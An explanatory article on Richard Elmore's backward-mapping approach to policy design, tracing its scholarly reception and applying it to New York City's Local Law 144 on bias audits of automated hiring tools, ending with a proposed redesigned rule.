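# Richard Elmore's backward mapping and its use in designing AI policy

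## What backward mapping is and how to do it

Backward mapping is a way of designing public policy. The analyst starts with the specific behaviour that creates the need for a policy, works back through the organisations that can affect it, and only then decides what the law or programme should be. Richard Elmore, an American scholar of education policy, set out the method in *Backward mapping* (1979), published in *Political Science Quarterly*. He credited the basic idea to Mark Moore of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Elmore presented it as the reverse of forward mapping, his name for the usual practice of starting with the policymaker's intent and spelling out what each lower level must do.

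Elmore wrote about schools and job training, but the problem he addressed arises wherever a government has to act through organisations it does not run, including when it regulates artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature can order an audit of a hiring algorithm or forbid the export of certain chips, but an auditor or a chip reseller decides what happens next. Writers on AI rules do not seem to have used his method by name.

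### Laws that changed little

During the 1960s the US government launched many social programmes as part of the Great Society and the War on Poverty. By the early 1970s researchers were asking why so many of them had changed so little in the places they were meant to help, even though the laws had passed and the money had been spent. Aguilar Villanueva (1993), in *La implementación de las políticas*, an anthology that includes Elmore's article in Spanish, describes those first studies as disenchanted but not resigned. He writes that people had long assumed politicians made decisions and officials carried them out, so when a programme failed they blamed incompetent or irresponsible officials. More programmes kept failing, and many of the failures turned out to come from the original decision.

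Early definitions of implementation still placed it after policymaking. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), implementation begins only once earlier decisions have set the goals, a legislature has passed the law and funds have been committed. The article quotes the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky in support: "You can't finish what you haven't started." The definition usefully separates a law that failed in practice from a bill that never passed. But it also means the goal is settled before anyone has looked at the places where the policy will be carried out, such as a classroom or a job centre.

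Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, later wrote of the "very pessimistic conclusions" of this first generation of studies, and he counted earlier work by Elmore among them. By 1979 Elmore had a different complaint, that the studies described a great deal but prescribed very little. Most were case studies by careful people who disliked generalising, and their advice to officials was scattered and vague. Elmore cited the political scientist Graham Allison's estimate that identifying the best option is about 10% of the work of getting a government to do something. The literature offered little practical guidance on the other 90%. Elmore wanted a logical sequence of questions that an official could ask before deciding anything. He admitted that such a scheme could easily be wrong, but he thought it mattered more that people could understand it well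 enough to argue with it.

### Forward mapping and the question of control

Forward mapping starts at the top, with the most precise statement of intent available. For a US federal policy, that might be the purpose Congress declared. The analyst then works out which agency regulations and administrative actions fit that purpose, and assigns each federal, state and local office a defined task. Finally, the analyst specifies an outcome by which to judge success, usually an observable effect on some group of people. The map can also show the main political actors and the bargains they need to strike if political support is doubtful, and the equipment that must exist at each stage if the policy depends on a technology such as emission controls. Elmore found the same logic in the policy analysis textbooks of his day and in project-planning techniques such as the critical path method.

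In Elmore's view, the textbooks left out that forward mapping makes sense only if policymakers control the organisational, political and technical processes that decide how a policy turns out. People who use forward mapping rarely check whether policymakers have that control. Elmore called the belief in it a noble lie and thought it suited those who held it. Administrators can defend their own discretion (their freedom to decide how, or whether, to apply a rule) by tracing their authority to elected politicians. Policy analysts can defend their jobs by pointing to the decision-makers who need their advice. Neither group has much reason to consider that most of what happens during implementation may have little to do with policymakers' intentions.

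The belief also narrows the choice of remedies. When a programme fails, a forward mapper tends to propose clearer directives and better-defined responsibilities. Those help if vagueness caused the failure, but not if a school has nobody who can teach the new course.

How much control policymakers have is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a good deal from one policy to another. Implementation scholars later split over this question into "top-down" and "bottom-up" schools, and in 1985 Elmore argued for using both approaches together.

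### Why long chains fail

Pressman and Wildavsky gave the best-known reason to doubt control from the top. In *Implementation* (1973), they followed a federal job-creation programme in Oakland, California, and looked at how many separate agreements it needed from people with different priorities. If a programme needs *n* independent agreements, each with probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *p*ⁿ. When each agreement has a 95% chance, the programme's chance of success falls below 50% at the fourteenth agreement and is about 2.8% with 70. Even at 99% each, the chance of getting all 70 is only 49%.

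Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that people who fail to get an agreement usually try again, and that they bundle several agreements into one deal. If each of the 70 agreements gets two independent attempts, its chance of success rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the programme's chance rises from 2.8% to about 84%. Bundling the 70 agreements into ten deals, each with a 95% chance, raises the programme's chance to about 60%.

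Bowen's correction is valid but incomplete, because a second attempt is not always independent of the first. An official who was on holiday last week may sign this week, but one whose budget would shrink will probably refuse again. The more pessimistic calculation therefore fits best where refusals are firm and each party negotiates alone. A designer who knows which agreements are like this has information that neither calculation provides.

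Elmore accepted multiplying the probabilities of each agreement a policy needs, but he thought it had become too easy to use this method to show that any policy would fail. He was more interested in how agencies react to failure. An agency that distrusts its subordinates adds checks and approvals, and each approval is another agreement to obtain and another point where the policy can stall. Subordinates learn to wait for instructions. Tighter control can therefore lower the chance of success, so Elmore recommended a short route between the resources and the person whose behaviour matters.

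Having few levels between a policy and the problem it addresses means trusting the people who deal with the problem directly. Elmore's 1980 monograph, *Complexity and Control*, distinguishes hierarchical control, which superiors exercise through authority, supervision, regulation and coercion, from delegated control, which people exercise over their own actions through responsibility, initiative and discretion. Elmore had already made the case for delegating in his 1979 article. He argued that formal authority runs down an organisation while the informal authority that comes from skill and closeness to the work runs up it, and that a head office depends for results on people with knowledge it lacks. Delegating means that different offices will do the same task differently. Elmore counted this as a gain because the variation shows how people have adapted to problems that nobody at the top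 foresaw.

Elmore knew he was arguing against a respectable tradition. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, whom he quotes, held that democracy presupposes that replacing a few people at the top will change what thousands of employees do. On that view, discretion at the bottom is at best a necessary evil. Elmore answered that uniform solutions from a great distance are unreliable, except for work that must follow a tight routine, such as airline safety inspections. Much safety regulation is work of that kind.

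### The steps

Elmore gives the sequence twice in the article, with small differences. In order, the analyst has to:

1. Describe the target behaviour, meaning the specific act or decision that the policy is supposed to change. It lies at the lowest level of the process, where the acts of officials meet the choices of private people.
2. State an objective, first as a set of operations (what some organisation will do at that point) and then as the effects those operations should have.
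3. Go back up through the implementing organisations one level at a time, asking at each level what ability this unit has to affect the target behaviour, and what resources it needs in order to do so.
4. Direct resources to the units likely to have the most effect.
5. Choose the instrument, such as a mandate, a grant or a disclosure rule, that will get the resources there.

Elmore combines the last two because he treats the policy as the device that sends resources to the right units. Separating them makes it harder to introduce a favourite policy instrument too early.

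The analyst describes a behaviour before setting an objective because the objective must be written as operations, meaning things that somebody can do on a working day. To write it, the analyst needs to know what people at the delivery level do now. The delivery level is the people or unit whose acts directly produce the target behaviour, such as teachers or auditors. "The job counsellor phones the employer before sending an applicant" meets this requirement, whether or not it is a good idea, while "improve coordination" does not.

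The two questions in the third step can have different answers for the same unit. A local office may be well placed to change what people do but have no money, while a national office may have the money but no contact with them. Some levels will be able neither to affect the behaviour nor to give anything useful to those that can. The arithmetic of joint action is a reason to leave such levels out of the chain.

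Besides money, the resources Elmore lists include the knowledge of lower-level administrators, the incentives that people face and the bargaining between political actors at different levels. A policymaker can influence these only indirectly. The point about bargaining came from federal programmes in the cities. Martha Derthick had studied a plan to build new communities on surplus federal land, which failed because local support never developed into strong coalitions. Local people will bargain only if they can gain something worth having, and a statute that fixes every term in advance leaves them nothing to bargain over.

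The method also uses a more modest standard of success than forward mapping, which compares the outcome with the original intention. Elmore judges success against how far public organisations can change private behaviour, which is often not very far. Officials may find this standard realistic, but voters who remember what a minister promised may think it excuses the minister for failing to deliver.

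Elmore left the choice of instrument until last, which put him at odds with some economists of the period. Charles Schultze, for example, argued that policymakers should treat coercion as a scarce resource and work through private incentives as much as they can. Elmore was willing to conclude that a market-like instrument was right after looking at the people and the setting. He would not start from one, because creating an artificial market is also an organisational problem, and he saw little evidence that it was easier than making a large bureaucracy respond.

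Elmore's backward mapping is sometimes confused with two practices that have similar names. Both start from a desired result, while Elmore's analyst starts from something people are doing now. In programme planning and evaluation, a "theory of change" starts from long-term goals and works back to the changes that must happen earlier, as the Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) explain. The Center for Theory of Change's *Backwards Mapping and Connecting Outcomes* calls this "backwards mapping". In teaching, "backward design" starts from the standards that students should meet by the end of a course, according to the Glossary of Education Reform's *backward design* entry. Discourses on Learning in Education's *Backward Design* gives "backward mapping" as another name for it.

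### Jobs for young people

The long example in the 1979 article is a real federal review of youth employment policy. The Youth Employment and Demonstration Projects Act of 1977, which paid for local job and training schemes, was about to expire, and much of the debate was about funding. Funds went from the US Department of Labor to local government units called prime sponsors, which ran job training and made their own agreements with local schools. Under part of the Act, 22% of the funds had to go to programmes that sponsors and schools ran jointly. Defenders of the education system said that education agencies would take more interest in youth employment if they had their own source of funds. Others replied that the important thing was for sponsors and schools to work together locally, and that sending money through federal and state education departments would not necessarily help. Officials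 also worried that nobody knew much about what worked, and that the schemes had weak links with private employers.

Elmore thought these worries were sensible but not usable as stated. Each started with a broad federal objective, followed by the question of how to make people act accordingly. Nobody had said what cooperation between a sponsor and a school would involve, which decision it was supposed to change, or who would make that decision.

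Elmore started instead from the transaction between a young person and an employer. Its outcome depends mostly on what employers want in a new recruit, what sort of job the young person wants, and the state of the local labour market. Federal policy controls none of these directly. The public bodies closest to the transaction are schools and training programmes, which can try to make young people more employable or to change what employers look for. They have different legal bases, since state governments create the schools and mostly leave local bodies to run them, while the federal government created the training organisations that local sponsors manage. What they offer and how well they work together vary widely by place.

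Elmore could then list the decisions that matter. Schools and training programmes decide who gets which service. Young people decide what training to take and which jobs to look for, and employers decide whom to hire. No administrator can standardise these choices. Matching a seventeen-year-old to a course, for example, takes judgement about whether that person needs basic skills, work experience or just help looking for a job. Elmore restated the federal task as making it more likely that these decisions together leave young people better able to find work. He expected money directed to the points where people exercise discretion to achieve more than a plan prescribing how everyone should behave.

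Federal officials have an obvious interest in local cooperation, because a single well-organised local body is easy to fund. The advantage is much less clear to someone running a training course. Before choosing a funding channel, an official using backward mapping would want to know whether joint programmes lead schools to offer different services, or employers to hire people they would otherwise have turned away. If they do neither, the 22% rule does little beyond making administration tidier in Washington.

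### From the classroom to the legislature

In his 1980 monograph, Elmore illustrates backward mapping with "320(d)", a fictional programme for teaching reading and mathematics. He starts in the classroom and moves to the school district, the state education department and then the legislature, where the analysis ends in amendments to the law. The same steps work for any programme of this kind, and made-up answers are enough to illustrate them.

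Suppose a state pays for extra reading lessons and the pupils are still behind. A forward mapper would start with the statute and look for districts that had broken its terms, while a backward mapper would sit in a classroom and watch what a teacher does when a pupil cannot follow the text. The target behaviour might be that she carries on with the rest of the class because she has no time to stop and no quick way to find out what he has missed. The objective, stated as an operation, might be that she tests each pupil in the first month and spends two hours a week with those who are behind. Stated as an effect, it might be that most of those pupils can read the class text by spring.

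The district is the nearest level above the school. It can hire an assistant to take the class for those two hours and pay for training in the tests, if it has the money and is allowed to spend it differently in different schools. The state department cannot watch thousands of classrooms, but it can find out which districts are getting results and send their teachers to talk to the others. For that it needs reading specialists more than inspectors. The legislature, which is further away still, controls the money and the conditions attached to it. An amendment based on these answers would move funds from compliance checks to district staff and drop any report that takes up the teacher's two hours.

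If one answer changes, the amendment changes too. If the teachers already have the time and the tests, but the district moves them to a different school every autumn, more training money is wasted and the law should deal with the transfers.

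## When the method can be relied on: objections, replies and evidence

Elmore's 1979 article appeared as implementation researchers were dividing into two schools. Top-down researchers start from a policy decision, usually a statute, and ask how far officials and the public acted as it required. Bottom-up researchers start from the people who deal with a problem locally and ask what they are trying to do. Sabatier, who had built a leading top-down framework with Daniel Mazmanian, listed Elmore's article among bottom-up work. Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, used "backward mapping" as another name for the whole bottom-up approach.

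The bottom-up label fits Elmore only loosely, because most bottom-up researchers wanted to describe what happens. Sabatier took Benny Hjern and his colleagues in Berlin as the school's representatives. In one project they drew a random sample of small firms, asked managers about their main problems and whom they had contacted for help, and followed those contacts up to banks and government agencies. Elmore's analyst also works upward, but to design a policy, so only some objections to the bottom-up school apply to Elmore.

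### What the centre can change

Sabatier accepted much of the bottom-up case. He agreed that top-down researchers tended to treat everyone except the lawmakers as an obstacle, and that their models worked badly where no single statute or agency dominated. He also admitted that he and Mazmanian had been wrong to insist on clear and consistent objectives, since very few programmes have them.

But he thought bottom-up researchers overrated the power of local people to frustrate the centre. They took local people's preferences and resources as given, without asking who had shaped them. For example, a researcher interviewing officials of California's coastal commissions in the 1970s would have found them keen to protect the environment. The law's drafters had divided appointments between state and local governments to make that likely. Similarly, environmental groups often went to court over air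 pollution because the drafters of the 1970 Clean Air Act had worked to give them legal standing.

Sabatier aimed this criticism at Hjern's group. It applies less to Elmore, whose analyst asks what each higher level can do. But the analyst could still go wrong by asking only about present powers. Someone mapping back from a polluting factory in 1969 might have left out environmental groups because they did not yet have the rights that the Act would give them. The analyst can avoid this by also asking what each unit could do if the law gave it different powers or staff.

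The coastal commissions also provide evidence in Elmore's favour. They were better at protecting scenic views than at getting the public onto the beach. They had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, while public access required the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. So a top-down researcher had found the same problem with long chains that led Elmore to recommend shortening them.

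### Who sets the goal

Linder and Peters objected that bottom-up writers turn a description into a prescription. Front-line staff do shape what a policy becomes, but it does not follow that they should. Voters elect governments to make policy, and if the people carrying it out dislike the result, Linder and Peters wrote, "perhaps they should stand for election at the next opportunity." They borrowed an example from Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, in which a British home secretary wants better relations between the police and black youths. Racist attitudes among officers would affect the policy's results, but nobody should adjust the policy to suit those attitudes. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, raised the similar problem that officials with discretion do not answer to voters.

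Elmore invited this objection by praising discretion so warmly. But starting from what an officer does on the street does not mean approving of it, since the target behaviour is by definition something the policy is meant to change. The analysis might lead to closer supervision or dismissals. The objection is stronger against Elmore's preference for delegating than against working backward, because an analyst who has decided in advance to trust the people delivering a policy will have little to offer when the officers are the problem.

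Linder and Peters also feared that governments would end up doing whatever existing organisations could do with the least disruption. Their example is Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which they thought the government had implemented well enough but designed badly. The government chose social insurance because it had run such programmes before. But this insurance makes patients pay part of the cost, to discourage unnecessary treatment, and many older people cannot increase their earnings as those payments rise.

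Medicare is an odd example of Elmore's method, because he told analysts not to start by picking a familiar instrument. An analyst who started with a retired person putting off a doctor's visit because of the fee would have seen the difficulty at once. The worry about low ambitions is more serious. In *The Theory–Practice Issue in Policy Implementation Research*, O'Toole (2004) recalls interviewing political appointees of President Reagan who were enthusiastic about implementation research because they expected more studies to reveal more failures and so build support for smaller government.

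Jan-Erik Lane, whom Linder and Peters quote at length, raised the objection that Elmore's 1979 article answers least well. He pointed out that the behaviours that might create a need for policy are practically unlimited, and asked how the analyst should choose among them. An analyst studying youth unemployment could start from an employer's decision to reject an applicant or from a pupil's decision to leave school early, and the two starting points would probably produce different laws. That choice is political, and someone with the authority to make it has to do so before the analysis can start.

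### Mapping in both directions

In *Forward and Backward Mapping*, Elmore (1985) revised the method by combining it with forward mapping, which he had criticised, and called the combination "reversible logic". The designer draws both maps for the same policy and uses each to correct the other. If the forward map gives a task to an office that cannot affect the behaviour, the designer can drop the task or move it. If the people at the delivery level need a legal power, the forward map should show whether the legislature can grant it.

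O'Toole describes the revised method as encouraging officials to look for less obvious points of leverage and to remember that a policy is seldom the only influence on people. It also allows that central decisions can have real effects at much lower levels.

Using both maps meets most of Sabatier's objection, because the analysis includes the centre's powers from the start. It also gives Lane an enacted goal and puts elected officials back at the beginning, as Linder and Peters wanted. It does not settle what to do when the two maps conflict. A legislature may want every applicant treated identically, while the people handling applications get better results by varying the treatment. Someone still has to decide which matters more, and accountability is a good reason for the legislature to do so.

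Matland tried to establish when each approach is suitable. He classified policies by how ambiguous their goals and methods are and by how much conflict they cause.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Administrative implementation: a central authority has the information, resources and sanctions to get the result | Political implementation: the outcome depends on who has the power to enforce it |
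| **Ambiguous policy** | Experimental implementation: the outcome depends on local conditions and on who takes part | Symbolic implementation: the outcome depends on the strength of local coalitions |

Backward mapping should be most useful for ambiguous policies, where a designer cannot predict the result from the text of the law. It should add least to administrative implementation. When a policy is clear but bitterly contested, the analyst can still use the method to find out who will resist, but then needs a way to overcome the resistance.

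Scholars disagree about how much progress this was. Sabatier later wrote that theoretical work on implementation had "essentially ground to a halt" in the late 1980s, and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, had not succeeded. O'Toole was more optimistic, and thought that almost everyone had moved past a "rather sterile" dispute and that research had partly confirmed both approaches, though he did not expect an agreed theory soon.

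### Companies that gain by evading

Elmore's main examples involve teachers and job counsellors, who usually want the pupil or the applicant to do well but lack the time, money or knowledge to help. Rules on AI mostly apply to private companies, which may profit from breaking them. The extra discretion that helps a teacher who knows the class would also make it easier for a company to leave a bad test result out of a report.

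In his 1980 monograph, Elmore wrote that once a policy relies mainly on regulation and compliance, "the game is essentially lost". Taken literally, that would make his method useless for most AI law and most food hygiene law. In 1997, however, Daniel Fiorino argued for using backward mapping in regulatory reform.

Fiorino's position is easier to defend, because regulation sometimes works on people who do not want it. Sabatier reports that US air pollution authorities did better at regulating vehicle emissions than at reducing the miles people drove. He attributes this to better understanding and control of the factors involved. O'Toole gives the example of the American South in the civil rights era, where officials backed by oversight and the threat of sanctions could get uniform action even though many of the local officials who had to comply were firmly opposed.

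When a company seems unwilling to comply, the analyst first has to find out whether it is able to. If it isn't, the remedy may be the kind of help Elmore had in mind, such as training or a workable test. If it is able but refuses, the penalty and the chance of detection matter more. A company that cares only about money will comply when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from evasion. If evasion is worth $2 million and the regulator catches one case in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. If the regulator catches two in five, the penalty only has to exceed $5 million.

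Working backward helps here because it directs attention to the people who could notice the evasion, such as an employee, a customer or an outside auditor. The analyst can ask what each would need to report it, perhaps legal protection, access to records or a fee that the company does not control. Those people may deserve more discretion even when the company's managers deserve less. The sums are crude because some managers obey the law without calculating. Rules designed for the worst company can also be a heavy burden on the others.

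Analysts will also find it harder to learn what an unwilling company is doing. Sabatier warned that researchers who rely on participants' perceptions are limited to what those participants perceive. This is a minor problem when studying busy teachers, but a much worse one when studying a company that benefits from being misunderstood. The analyst will need evidence from documents, inspections or former employees as well as interviews.

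Starting with the company can still turn up things a regulator would miss. Sabatier cites Kenneth Hanf's study of pollution control in the Netherlands, which found that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected firms' pollution controls more than the government's pollution programmes did. A researcher who started from the pollution statute would have had difficulty reaching that conclusion.

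### What studies using the method found

Recesso (1999), in *First Year Implementation of the School to Work Opportunities Act Policy*, used backward mapping to study a 1994 federal law that funded links between schools and employers. A consortium of 47 school districts in upstate New York had agreed to take part, and 44 of them had a full high school. Recesso surveyed 39 high school administrators, and 24 replied. He used their answers to score each school out of 114 on how much of the programme it had put in place. He then compared the scores with profiles of each school's student performance, local environment and use of computers.

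Schools could join the consortium without doing much, and 14 of the 24 scored 30 points or fewer in the first year. No single profile explained the variation in scores. The three together explained about half of it, but neither year's result met the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.088 for the first year and 0.077 for the second).

Even these results are weaker than they look. The published *F*-statistics imply that each regression included only 13 schools. Adjusting for three predictors and so few schools reduces the variation explained to about a third. The administrators were also rating their own schools, and their ratings were not significantly associated with the district superintendents' ratings. Recesso reports very high correlations (0.76 to 0.91 in the first year) between a school's score and its commitment to various kinds of staff training. But the training items supplied up to 50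 of the score's 114 points, so some correlation was inevitable.

The interviews are more useful to a policy designer. Some school leaders understood the programme as career exploration, so they arranged tours, speakers and job shadowing and did less of the work-based learning that needed more resources. At least two schools stayed out at first because their leaders read the law narrowly, but those leaders changed their minds after seeing the programme running elsewhere. A designer who knew this might fund visits between schools before funding clearer guidance.

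Recesso concluded that backward mapping was an effective way to explain differences in implementation. He did not test whether policies designed by backward mapping do better than others, because he was studying a law Congress had already passed and had no second policy to compare it with. Caroline Dyer did not test this either in her 1999 study of Operation Blackboard, an Indian programme to improve primary schools. She also used backward mapping to research how officials and schools carried out an existing policy.

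O'Toole wrote in 2004 that Elmore's ideas had produced "no discernible empirical 'testing'". He did not think this counted against them, because Elmore was offering practitioners a way to think about a problem and was not trying to predict results. That defence is fair if backward mapping is treated as a list of questions, but the claim that it produces better laws needs more evidence. Some of that evidence would be easy to get. Two teams could draft rules for the same problem, one working forward and the other backward, and outsiders could then look for loopholes in both drafts.

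### When to use it

Until someone runs such a comparison, the case for the method rests on argument and on studies of particular programmes. Backward mapping is most likely to help when:

- people at the delivery level broadly accept the aim but lack the time, money or skill to achieve it;
- many public and private bodies share the work and none is in charge, as Sabatier found in job training, or there is no authority at the top, which O'Toole says is typical of international agreements;
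- the designer needs to know why results differ from place to place, and an average would hide the reason.

It is likely to mislead when:

- nobody with the authority to do so has decided which behaviour is the problem;
- the analyst treats each organisation's present powers and staff as fixed;
- the people being regulated profit from the behaviour and are also the main source of information about it;
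- the task is well understood, everyone has to do it the same way, and one agency is able to enforce it.

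## Working backward to an AI audit rule

A search of one large preprint archive found no paper on AI rules that cites Elmore. Some recent work uses a similar method under other names. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, in response to the more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025. They want lawmakers to name the harm that worries them and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. Their chain of actors has seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, firms that deploy applications, enabling platforms and end users.

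This is close to Elmore's method, but a harm is a broader starting point than a decision. Biased hiring, for example, can involve a vendor that built a poor tool, an employer that bought it and a recruiter who trusts its scores too much. Looking for the best-placed actor tends to pick out one of them, while asking what each can do and what each would need may divide the work among all three.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, start with the person affected. A person's chance of challenging a benefits decision made with AI may depend on what the governor and legislators decide, what an advisory body recommends and how the agency spends its money. They therefore read all of a state's AI documents together and ask who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain and who can correct the decision. They interviewed nine members of North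 Carolina's AI Leadership Council and examined 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people AI may affect, but the document that sets this duty creates no enforceable right.

Their questions test a law or plan that somebody has already drafted, whereas Elmore's analyst has not yet chosen one. The questions also check whether a remedy formally exists, which is easier to establish than whether claimants get it. But their distinction between an organisation's duty and a right that a person can use helps in examining New York City's law on hiring software.

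### What New York required

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using it.

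For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides that by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

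The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, though discrimination law still applies. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, say the law is based on a theory of transparency. Applicants would learn how a tool treated people like them, employers would worry about their reputations, and vendors would gradually build fairer tools.

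For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer might use no such tool or might have decided that the law did not cover the one it used, and an outsider cannot tell which.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report they cite estimates that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law may not cover all of it.

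### Starting from the employer's decision

Suppose a head of recruitment has a tool that selects Black applicants much less often than white ones, and has to decide whether to keep using it. This decision is a sensible target behaviour because it directly affects who gets an interview. Local Law 144 requires steps around the decision but does not regulate the decision itself.

Someone could instead start from an applicant deciding whether to ask for a human to review the application. That would lead to a law about notices, which New York's law partly is. But applicants can put little pressure on an employer. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, points out that they may struggle to understand a table of impact ratios, or fear that opting out will count against them.

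As an operation, the objective could be that once a year someone with authority to drop the tool sees how it has treated the company's own applicants, then changes it, stops using it or records why the company needs it. The intended effect is that fewer people lose the chance of a job because a tool disadvantages their group without good reason.

Elmore's two questions then have different answers for each body involved:

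| | What can it do about the decision? | What does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Drop the tool, change the cut-off score or rely on it less | Results for its own applicants and a reason to act on them |
| **Tool vendor** | Change the tool for every customer and supply records | A duty to share records, or customers who insist on it |
| **Auditor** | Measure the bias and warn the employer | Complete data, a standard method and protection from pressure by the client |
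| **City agency** | Find employers that have not complied and penalise them | A list of who uses which tools, and staff who can check audits |
| **City council** | Decide which tools are covered and what follows a bad result | Evidence about how employers use the tools, and a way to reach vendors outside the city |

The employer has the most direct control, and the law also left it to decide whether its tool was covered. The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's 2023 rule, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One of the people Groves quotes explained the loophole: "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something." Two employers could buy the same product and reach different conclusions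 about whether the law covered it.

Employers also have a motive to use the loophole. Another interviewee, who had worked at a vendor, said that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8 because it could be grounds for a lawsuit. A company that expects a bad result is therefore better off deciding that the law does not apply. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8 in the 13 separate reports that the student investigators' study collected. This may be because most hiring tools are fairly unbiased or because employers with bad results kept quiet, and the published audits cannot show which.

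### Who has the data

An auditor needs to know which applicants the tool selected and which groups they belonged to. The employer is legally required to get the audit done, but the vendor often has the records. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023, and several described trouble getting data from vendors. Some vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers also made data harder to get. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the necessary data.

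Some employers had never collected the data. One company had no record of its applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because about half the US population is. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the city does not allow. These accounts come from a small group, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, so they are weaker evidence of how common each problem is than of what kinds of problem arise.

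The city lets employers pool their data, which helps those with few applicants. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. DCWP's guidance does not require the employers in the pool to be hiring for the same kind of job. A bank's audit could therefore be based mainly on data from people who applied to work in shops, and the bank's head of recruitment would learn little from it about how the tool treats the bank's own applicants.

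Missing data can change the result even when the auditor does everything correctly. In a worked example in the 2023 rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The example leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If just 22 of those were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that real tools could often violate that rule.

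The law could have given vendors duties of their own. Two accounts from the same research project differ on why it didn't. Groves writes that early versions of the law covered vendors and that lobbying shifted the duty to employers. Groves and colleagues attribute the omission mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors were likely to be based in New York. A council with enough votes can resist lobbying, but if jurisdiction is the obstacle, it has to reach vendors indirectly, most easily through their customers. The city could forbid employers to use a tool unless its vendor has agreed to give the auditor the relevant records.

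### What auditors and the city can do

Employers can learn something new from an auditor. Some clients shared as little data as they could until the first results suggested a problem, then gave full access. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. The same auditor said the law had got clients to think about responsible AI. So at least some employers will respond to information, as Elmore's teachers would.

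The employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. The rule bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The rule also gives auditors a lot of freedom over the data. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would produce "stellar results". It therefore makes sense for the rule to fix the sampling method but leave auditors free to interpret an unusual dataset.

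The city agency has difficulty finding out who should have had an audit. It has relied on complaints, and its guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. An applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know either.

Even people who did complain might not have reached the right office. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's 311 helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the New York State Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The agency had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When judging possible violations, the agency didn't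 use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

Groves blames low compliance partly on small penalties. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 for the missing audit alone. That might not worry a large bank, but it would worry many employers if they expected to pay it. If the chance of getting caught were one in a hundred, the expected fine would be about $5,500, so better detection would probably raise compliance more than a higher maximum fine would.

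### What a redesigned rule would say

The instrument comes last. Based on these answers, a new rule could have five main provisions:

1. The rule covers any software that scores, ranks or filters people who apply for a job in the city. An employer that thinks its software has too little influence to matter must name the product and explain to the agency how recruiters use it.
2. An employer may use a covered tool only if the vendor has agreed to give the auditor the records of that employer's applicants. Employers with too few applicants may pool their records with others hiring for similar jobs.
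3. The auditor tests the whole year's applicants, reports how much missing data could change the results, and sends the report to both the employer and the agency.
4. If the ratio for a group is below 0.8, and the group is large enough for a reliable result, a named manager has 60 days to change the tool, stop using it or explain in writing why the job requires it.
5. The agency publishes the reports in one place and inspects a random sample of employers each year, including some that did not file a report.

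Groves and colleagues had already recommended several of these changes, including duties for vendors, better access to data and a central collection of audits. A central collection would also preserve old results. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

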